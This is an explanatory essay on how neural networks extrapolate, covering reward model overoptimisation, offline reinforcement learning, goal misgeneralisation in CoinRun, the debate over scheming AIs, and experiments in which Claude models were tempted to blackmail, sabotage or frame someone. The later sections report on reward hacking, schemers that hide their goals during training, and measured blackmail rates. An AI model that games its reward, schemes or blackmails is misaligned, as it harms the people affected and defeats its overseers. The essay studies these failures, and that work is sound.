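The choice of optimiser can change the function a network learns even when the data and architecture stay the same. Adam, which is standard for large models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks without biases. In their data, one class had clusters at the upper right and lower right, and the other had a single cluster on the left. They prove that gradient descent learns to classify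 by the sign of $x_1$. Adam without momentum learns a kinked boundary, and in a very wide network it classifies by the sign of $3x_1+|x_2|$.

At $(-1,4)$ the first rule gives −1 and the second gives +1, and they disagree along the whole ray through that point. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but the two optimisers also produced different boundaries in experiments without these assumptions. A forecast based on gradient descent is therefore unreliable for a network trained with Adam. The gradient-share measure is also less exact, because Adam's rescaling can move the weights outside the span of the training gradients. If a unit is off at every training input, its weights still don't change unless weight decay shrinks them.

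According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the behaviour of networks without skip connections can depend on the ratio of width to depth, so a wide network can still be too deep for the infinite-width formulas. The width test should therefore keep the depth fixed. Networks with skip connections have different infinite-depth limits depending on how strongly each layer's contribution is scaled down, and the review says it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

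### What counts as far away in a transformer

A language model's tokens come from a fixed list, so an unfamiliar input is a new sequence of familiar tokens. Layer normalisation limits the size of the model's activations, so the input's novelty appears in their direction. The useful comparison is between the activations this input produces and those that training inputs produce in the same layer.

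A change in sequence length alone can make a network's activations unlike those in training. Suppose an attention head, the part of a transformer that gathers information from other positions, gives one important token a score of 5 and all others a score of 0. The softmax gives that token a weight of 0.94 in a sequence of ten tokens, but only 0.13 in a sequence of 1,000.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when its behaviour on shorter training inputs can simulate its internal behaviour on the longer ones. For example, an attention head that computes the fraction of *a*'s by averaging over all positions outputs 0.3 both for 300 *a*'s among 1,000 tokens and for three among ten. A single *a* among 1,000 tokens gives 0.001, which no sequence of ten tokens can match. The training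 inputs have to be long enough to produce values close to those on the longer inputs.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all sequences up to a certain length, they agree on all longer ones. This condition is nearly impossible to check directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ sequences of length ten alone. Neither this theorem nor *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows whether gradient descent finds a network that agrees with the target.

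*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves a theorem about training itself for one family of tasks. It shows that after training on the two shortest tasks, transformers that write out intermediate steps solve much longer tasks almost perfectly, up to a length that grows as a power of the problem's size parameter. The proof follows the attention weights as they grow, so it does not rely on a fixed kernel, but it applies only to a simplified architecture and specially constructed tasks.

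A prompt made up of numbers can also be unfamiliar as a whole because of its scale. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses simplified transformers that infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. If the training inputs always had variance 1, the paper's error formula implies that doubling every input in a long prompt makes the model's prediction four times the correct answer. The examples still determine the function, but the model's weights are tuned to the scale of the training inputs.

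### How pretraining changes what is unfamiliar

Most large models train first on broad data (pretraining) and then on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). An input unlike anything in the fine-tuning data may resemble something from pretraining, and the model may then represent it much like the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data alone are therefore a poor guide to which inputs the model will represent differently from those examples.

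*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites evidence that a language model's output changes almost linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. Where that holds, we can compute the kernel at the pretrained weights before fine-tuning starts and use kernel regression to predict how fine-tuning will change the output at a new input. This works even though pretraining was far from the kernel regime. The same kernel gives the gradient share, which measures how much of the new input's gradient lies outside the fine-tuning directions.

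The wide ReLU network that learned $f(x)=x$ from positive numbers alone returned 0 on average for negative ones. If pretraining had instead produced a feature equal to $|x|$, and fine-tuning on the same positive numbers adjusted only the weight on this feature, the network would return 3 for an input of −3, because the feature has the same value for −3 and 3. That output is correct if the task is to report a number's absolute value and wrong if it is to repeat the number, but the fine-tuning data are the same for both tasks.

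## Judging learned reward and value functions outside their data

Extrapolation matters most when a network's output is a score and an optimiser searches for inputs that score highly. For example, a robot may choose the action with the highest estimated value, or developers may train a chatbot to write responses that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. In these systems, the scores determine which inputs the scoring network receives.

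### How search leaves the data

Choosing the input with the highest score tends to select one whose error is positive. Search therefore favours unfamiliar inputs partly because the score's errors are larger there. Suppose 100 unfamiliar inputs all have a true value of 0, and their scores have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 inputs.

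Where a ReLU network's score continues in a sloping straight line, it has no peak, so a search for higher scores moves uphill until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. With many inputs, a slope in any one of them is enough to push that input to its limit.

For example, let $x$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be $6x-x^2$. This peaks at 9 when $x=3$ and falls to 0 at $x=6$. The training data cover only lengths 0, 1 and 2, with rewards 0, 5 and 8. By Hanin's rules, the smallest-weight fit with a free linear term is $5x$ up to $x=1$ and $3x+2$ after that. This fit keeps rising as $x$ grows, so the search always picks the longest answer allowed.

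| Longest answer allowed | Score of the chosen answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | −40 |

Going slightly beyond the data helps because the true reward is still rising there. Further out, the true reward collapses while the learned score keeps rising steadily.

With layer normalisation, the mean prediction of the wide network whose kernel we used earlier, trained on the same three points, rises to 8.27 near $x=4.2$, then falls slowly towards 8.01. An unlimited search for the highest score therefore stops near 4.2, where the true reward is 7.6. But the mean prediction at $x=10$ is 8.18, still higher than for the best answer in the data, although the true reward there is −40. A single network's prediction also varies with its random starting weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 at $x=10$, which can easily move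 the highest score there.

If the score instead dropped to a constant beyond the data, such as the average label of 4.33, the search would stay at $x=2$. Kang and colleagues found that outputs often drift towards such a constant on unfamiliar inputs. A reward model's designer can't rely on this, because the drift occurs on typical unfamiliar inputs, and a search will find the exceptions, which are inputs that strongly activate a learned feature, like the speckled faces that raised the estimated age.

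### Value estimates that chase themselves

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards it receives. Many methods train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the training target is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is a search, and its result becomes a training label. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past steps and can't try anything new.

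In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup used the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that networks assign to unseen actions. They tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged robot with three kinds of data. The first dataset held a million varied steps from an agent trained with a lot of random exploration, and the second held a million steps from an expert. In the third test, two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced it.

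In all three tests, the offline agent, which couldn't act, did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The test with two agents is the most informative because both used the same data and algorithm. With expert data, the offline agent soon switched to actions the expert never took, because it estimated higher values for them. An agent that can act would try such an action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate.

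Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain the divergence with the tangent kernel. Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and let $x^*$ be the next state with its highest-scoring action. The error is $\delta=r+\gamma Q(x^*)-Q(x)$. A small step of size $\eta$ raises $Q(x)$ by $\eta\,\Theta(x,x)\,\delta$, but it also changes $Q(x^*)$ by $\eta\,\Theta(x^*,x)\,\delta$. The new error is

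$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\Big[1+\eta\big(\gamma\,\Theta(x^*,x)-\Theta(x,x)\big)\Big]\,\delta.$$

If $\gamma\,\Theta(x^*,x)$ is larger than $\Theta(x,x)$, the target moves away faster than the prediction approaches it, which Yue and colleagues call self-excitation. In a wide ReLU network without biases, if $x^*$ points in the same direction as $x$ but is $t$ times as long, then $\Theta(x^*,x)=t\,\Theta(x,x)$, and the error grows whenever $\gamma t>1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error grows even if $x^*$ is only 2% longer than $x$.

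With many recorded steps, the errors grow if a matrix built from these similarities has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue in networks of ordinary size and found that runs diverged when it was positive. For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, their theory predicts that the reciprocal of the error's size falls linearly and reaches zero at a specific training step. They fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a crash at step 605, which is when the network crashed.

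The forecast required observing most of the run first. It also relies on the assumption that the kernel and the highest-scoring actions settle down during training. Both did in the experiments, but Yue and colleagues say they don't understand why. The actions always settled at the border of the permitted range, which is where a sloping line reaches its highest value.

### Bounding the values

For the wide normalised network, no input is more similar to $x$ than $x$ itself, so $\gamma\,\Theta(x^*,x)$ is always smaller than $\Theta(x,x)$ and the error on a single recorded step shrinks. This doesn't prove the same for many steps, but normalisation helped in experiments. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the data for nine simulated walking tasks, adding layer normalisation raised the total score of one leading method from 50 to 300 and of another from 70 to 228. With all the data, it made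 little difference. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, did not prevent divergence.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give a simpler argument that $Q$ is bounded. If the last hidden layer is normalised, $Q$ is the product of a weight vector $w$ and a feature vector of limited length, so $|Q|$ is at most $|w|$ times the limit on that length. The paper takes this limit to be 1, but for $m$ normalised activations it is $\sqrt m$, or 16 for a layer of 256 units, so the bound is looser than stated. The bound also grows if $w$ keeps growing during training, so the kernel argument is still needed to explain why the values stop growing.

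Their agents could also collect new data. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, they gave the agents 22 human demonstrations. The agents outperformed earlier methods with layer normalisation but made no progress on any task without it.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained value networks on recorded data and then found the actions that maximised their outputs. The figures below show the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

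| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-scoring, no normalisation | Highest-scoring, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Normalisation limited the values but hardly moved the actions. A bounded score can still rise all the way to the border.

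The paper's remedy is to make predicted values decrease outside the data. It adds artificial training examples with impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range, and labels them with the lowest possible value. Predictions that have to reach a low value far away tend to decrease on the way there. The paper also multiplies all rewards by a large constant. In the kernel regime this would not help, because all mean predictions would grow by the same factor and keep their order. It worked when combined with normalisation because the features changed, and the measured kernel similarity between familiar and unfamiliar actions fell.

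Both this paper and Ball and colleagues illustrate overestimation with a toy target, the distance from the centre of a disc. This is a poor example because the distance keeps growing outside the disc, so linear extrapolation would be correct and the normalised network's lower predictions are wrong. Predicting values that decrease away from the data is a cautious choice for an agent that can't check its guesses, but those predictions may well be inaccurate.

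### Reward models of language models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which response they prefer, and then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90% of which were available for training proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

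They optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far this moved the distribution of responses by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score of best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

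where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak is at $n=54$, for example, all the gain is gone at about $n=440{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, though they inferred this from the shape of the curve and didn't examine the responses. They give the example of a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better, which is the one-dimensional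 case above.

Best-of-$n$ selects only among responses that the original model can produce, and the training pairs came from that model too. Its choices are therefore inside the training support in the strict sense, but they are so rare that the data contain almost nothing like them.

Methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons produce the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not fix the problem.

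### How much search the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, $M$, to the picture. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward. A response that appears in no comparison then has the average expected reward, whatever the data show about others. The best policy can only pick winners among the compared responses, of which there are at most $2M$. The expected maximum of that many normal variables grows like the square root of a logarithm, so at a KL divergence of $K$, the gain over the original model is at most proportional to

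$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 40%. Optimising much beyond $K\approx\log M$ gains nothing.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score reached by best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 8,192. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this score when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fit about equally well, so the square-root form is less certain for that proxy.

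The ideal proxy in this theory gives every unseen response the average score (the constant continuation), so its results level off under heavy optimisation but don't fall. Real reward models score unseen responses individually, and those scores can be useful or badly wrong. The models in the experiment had to do this because all 128 test prompts were new. The curve may have the predicted shape even though the assumption of independent rewards is false.

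According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimizing an imperfect proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, but it can also make it rise steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the sampling methods it covers, the expected true reward has at most one peak as search increases. One round of calibration can therefore find the amount of search that maximizes this reward, but it requires true scores for a sample of responses.

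### Why benchmark accuracy says little about the top scores

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly on a benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the model scores only the current policy's own responses, which may be quite different from those in the benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful to training. Its measures, which weight errors by how much harm they do, usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives error bounds with a separate term for the mismatch between the earlier policies that supplied the comparisons and the current policy.

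Even small changes to a benchmark can change which reward model ranks first. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed the inputs of a standard benchmark in 28 ways and compared seven reward models of the same type. The model that was most accurate on the original inputs lost first place under 18 of the transformations.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed parts of the input to reward models that score worked solutions, and found that removing the question affected the ranking of the solutions least. A model that adds one value for the question to another for the response would behave this way, because it ranks the same responses in the same order for every question. Such a model can perform well on ordinary data, where responses nearly always match their questions, but a search can then find a response that it scores highly for any question.

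*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept producing such responses until training collapsed.

### Bounded scores and correctly ordered scores

The result of a search for the highest score depends only on how the score orders the inputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that if a reward model overestimates every reward by the same amount, best-of-$n$ makes the same choices as it would with the true reward. Mapping a wrong score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order also leaves the choices unchanged, so it corrects none of the wrong ones. The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues limits how large the score can get but puts no condition on the order.

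Bounding the reward does help when training weighs it against another term. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference response from each response's score and apply the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to the difference. Their training also subtracts a penalty of 0.005 per unit of divergence from the starting model. Without the sigmoid, raising the difference from 3 to 10 adds 7 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for 1,400 units of divergence. With it, the reward rises only from 0.953 to nearly 1, which offsets the penalty for about 9 units. The sigmoid keeps responses in the same order, but training pushes the language model much less strongly toward extreme scores.

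In the main experiment, a language model with 2 billion parameters trained on unshaped scores won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons against the model it started from. It won 70.8% when trained with the sigmoid and 67.0% when each score was instead rescaled between the lowest and highest seen so far.

Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0.0%, even though clipped scores are bounded at any given moment, possibly because the limits rise with the scores. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version reached during training and mainly made it less important to stop at the right time. One of the four language models they tested showed no collapse even without the sigmoid.

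Limiting the search works differently, by keeping the optimiser away from inputs that the score ranks wrongly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, misspecified objective provably causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also find that limiting capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. In the answer-length example, the best result likewise comes at an intermediate limit, 3.

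Correcting the order requires information about the inputs that the search finds. In that example, suppose we check the answer of length 10 that the search chose and add its true reward of −40 to the data. Every smallest-weight fit now falls with slope −6 from $x=2$ onwards and peaks at a length between 1.6 and 2, where the true reward is at least 7. With this one added label, the search no longer chooses the answer with reward −40, though it still misses the true peak at length 3.

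For language models, this means collecting new comparisons on the current model's responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, where $\beta$ now comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good near its own data as the first was, and they expect it to fail when $k$ is large.

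## Judging claims about the goals of a trained agent

We can plot a reward model's output directly, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no output that represents its goal. The network maps observations to actions, and people infer the goal from the actions. A claim about what the agent will pursue in a new situation is therefore a claim about extrapolation. The theorems so far concern outputs at given inputs, so drawing conclusions about a goal from them requires further premises.

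### From outputs to goals

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that if two agents would act identically in every possible situation, a difference between their goals would have no practical consequences. This suggests that a forecast of an agent's action for every input would contain everything worth knowing about its goal.

No theorem provides such a forecast, and an agent's actions also determine its next inputs. If a forecast is right about 99.9% of single actions, and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a 1,000-step episode right only 37% of the time. But a claim about a goal is less detailed than a list of actions. "The agent will end up at the right-hand wall" can be true even if many of the steps are unpredictable.

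To get from a theorem to a claim of this kind, we need three premises:

1. We can write the goal as a function of some features of the situation, such as the distance to a coin, and the network's behaviour depends on those features.
2. In those features, the new situation differs from training in a way that a theorem covers, such as larger values, an unseen combination or a change in a feature that never varied.
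3. The agent's architecture and training meet the theorem's conditions, at least approximately.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen pixels as input. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

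The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills and used them to pursue something other than the reward.

The share of coins collected is misleading by itself, since an agent that runs to the right bumps into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored 3.63 points higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

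It is hard to say whether the agent's goal was to reach the tall wall or to move right. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, so "move right" describes its actions better.

But training also produced a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, and the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to those values. The critic and the part that chose actions shared one large convolutional network, yet they depended on different features. Someone who makes a claim about this agent's goal has to specify which part they mean.

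Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path is if an agent is pursuing one of a list of candidate goals with how probable it is if a simple device is reacting to whatever is in front of it. On a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for mostly random paths. The researchers generated these paths with a fixed recipe, not a trained network. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

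The premise about the kind of shift does better. Describe each image by two features: whether the end of the level is in view, and whether a coin is. In training, nearly every image had both or neither, and the test adds images with only one. If the critic's value $V$ is additive in these features, then

$$V(\text{end only})+V(\text{coin only})=V(\text{both})+V(\text{neither}).$$

Training therefore determines the sum of the two new values, but not how much goes to each. In the experiment, almost all the extra value went to the end of the level. For the actions, the relevant feature is the direction of the coin, which was always to the right in training. A network usually responds to a frozen feature as if it still had its training value, and the agent did so even beyond the wall.

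None of the theorems covers this training regime. The network was deep, trained with Adam and able to learn its own features, and its actions affected which images it received next. The theorems make the result unsurprising but do not imply it.

### Two cues that always agree in training

A small calculation shows how an agent can come to follow the wrong cue. Let $a$ be the direction of the end of the level and $b$ the direction of the coin, each +1 for right and −1 for left. In training $a=b$, and the correct output is their common value. Suppose the network's features are $3a$ and $b$, so its internal activity changes three times as much when the end of the level switches sides as when the coin does. With weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the output is

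$$f=3w_a\,a+w_b\,b,$$

and it fits the data whenever $3w_a+w_b=1$. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is $w_a=0.3$ and $w_b=0.1$. The output is then $0.9a+0.1b$.

If the end is to the right and the coin to the left, the output is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the agent goes right. Each cue's share is proportional to the square of its scale, so a 3 to 1 ratio of scales gives a 9 to 1 ratio of shares. If the scales are equal, the output is 0 when the cues conflict, and the model predicts neither direction.

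Feature learning can make the result even more one-sided. If each weight is the product of two trained weights, as in a diagonal linear network, weight decay in effect penalises $|w_a|+|w_b|$. The fit with the smallest penalty is then $w_a=\tfrac13$ and $w_b=0$, so the coin has no influence.

Now suppose the cues disagree in 2% of the training examples, and the correct output is always $b$. Only $f=b$ fits every example, however rare the disagreements are. But gradient descent corrects the balance between the cues about 140 times more slowly than it learns to follow both together, so an agent whose training stops early may still follow $a$.

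In practice, a little variety in the training levels was often enough. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. This fits the two-cue model, because placing the cheese one square from the corner barely separates the two cues, the cheese and the corner.

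The calculation assumes that the network represents the two cues as separate, fixed features, that training is regression on the correct action, and that we know the scales. We could estimate the scales before training by changing one cue at a time in the images and measuring how much the network's features change. Without such a measurement, 3 and 1 are numbers chosen to give the right answer.

In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The model can be made to fit this result by giving colour the larger scale, but it could have been made to fit the opposite result just as easily.

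The model also leaves out timing. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game with twice as many chests as keys, where agents earned rewards only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers suggest that agents may learn to value keys partly because they pick up keys more often than they open chests. Regression on correct actions has nothing that corresponds to this effect.

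### Whether the default carries over to goals

The argument for applying these theorems to goals is that networks have predictable defaults, whatever their outputs are used for. An agent's score for an action is an output like any other, so if training favours cues with large scales and ignores features that never varied, it should do so in an agent as well as in a classifier. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random starts, as we would expect if a bias in training, rather than chance, selected the proxy. But the proxy in each of their environments was easy to spot, so the experiments are little evidence of how well anyone could guess one in a more complicated setting.

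The argument against this is that a semantic shift changes which features matter, while theorems about inputs take the features as given. Suppose an office assistant learns to carry out requests from the manager's account, and later a thief gets the password. If the thief's message looks like an ordinary request, the assistant will carry it out, just as the network that read speed-limit signs kept giving its old answers after they had become wrong. If the message contains small signs of theft, the prediction depends on whether the network has a feature that responds to them, and how strongly.

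Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, reach a related conclusion with an economic model. A principal trains an agent in some states of the world. The agent adjusts its bias, the way its preferences differ from the principal's, and acts on the new bias in states where it had no training. In general, the principal should over-correct the agent in the trained states and consider the effect on the other states when choosing which to train. But if the agent's bias can vary across states in any way, training in one state has no value for the others, and the principal should train the states that matter most.

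The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Once we know which features a network uses and how strongly, we can often predict its default behavior, and this should be true of goals too. A claim about an agent's goals therefore deserves no more confidence than the claim about features it rests on. In CoinRun we can list the plausible cues and test them one by one, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

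### The dispute over counting arguments

A well-known argument about AI goals is meant to work without any knowledge of features. It concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. According to the argument, there are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

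Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the 992 has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the remaining problems, yet trained networks do generalise.

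Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to do this. The classifiers had a test accuracy below 53%, where chance was 50%, and their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with a test accuracy of 98.5%.

This is a good objection to counting every possibility equally, but it doesn't show that training favours good goals. Steven Byrnes, in a reply to Belrose and Pope, argued that a sensible count gives simple possibilities more weight, since a simple specification leaves more details free. Such a count no longer implies that networks fail to generalise, but it can still give schemers more weight, because "some arbitrary goal" may be a simpler specification than one particular good goal.

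Another participant brought up the CoinRun result with 2% of levels randomised. The agent learned to go for the coin, although it could have learned some strange rule that fitted only the 2,000 randomised levels. Byrnes answered that CoinRun agents are far from capable of scheming. This seems to be the crux, because an agent that follows the wrong cue makes mistakes when the cues conflict, and training corrects them. A successful schemer makes no such mistakes in training, whatever its goal, so no example of good behaviour distinguishes it from an honest agent.

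The outcome then depends entirely on the biases of training. The argument as stated in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) is that we should expect the more numerous kind only if we have no strong reason to expect the other.

Belrose and Pope think that the biases of networks give us a reason to doubt that training will produce a schemer. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour a lot in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because how sharply a function changes depends on which features we treat as its inputs. If a subtle sign in the text produces a large change in some internal feature, the schemer's behaviour can change gradually with that feature and still change a lot when the sign appears. Small changes in text can already have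 large effects on a language model's output, as when adding the word "not" to a prompt reverses the model's answer.

The results on frozen features give them somewhat better support. If the feature "this is real use" was never true in training, the network ignores it by default. But those results concern networks trained from scratch. A language model may have learned from its pretraining text to tell tests from real use, and that feature may already affect its behaviour.

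Belrose and Pope also argue that an internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that more search would lead the planner to exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but not to blackmail the hospital's administrators. Their prediction matches what we know about searching against learned scores, but it is only partly reassuring because a hospital that never operates is also a failure.

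"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Its parody of the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate, but an estimate this low needs positive evidence about training's biases. The essay covers those biases only briefly and leaves the details to a later post.

### How alignment training carries over in language models

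Recent experiments on language models directly test how far trained behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put versions of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of additional training and measured the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

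| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked the least like the test. In those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, while in the test the model itself had to act, using software tools. Yet training on the advice data was about 28 times as efficient as the best training on temptations similar to those in the test, so similarity of the raw inputs would have been a poor predictor of efficiency here.

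The model trained on the advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included temptations similar to those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The two-cue model suggests an explanation. Resisting a temptation is consistent with both the rule "refuse in scenes like this one" and the rule "act on these principles". A response that also explains the principles is harder to produce from the first rule alone, so training data with such explanations better distinguish the two rules. Consistent with this, misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave).

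But no theorem predicted this, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation. They tried many datasets while tracking the test scores, so part of the improvement on the test may come from selection, which makes the broader audit better evidence.

They also think that where safety training covers too little, the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, which often comes from science fiction. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This fallback behaviour depends on the content of a huge body of text, so we can't derive it from the architecture as we can the straight lines of a ReLU network.

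In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values, which shows that the earlier text matters. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would have been the same for both models, so it would have been wrong about at least one of them.

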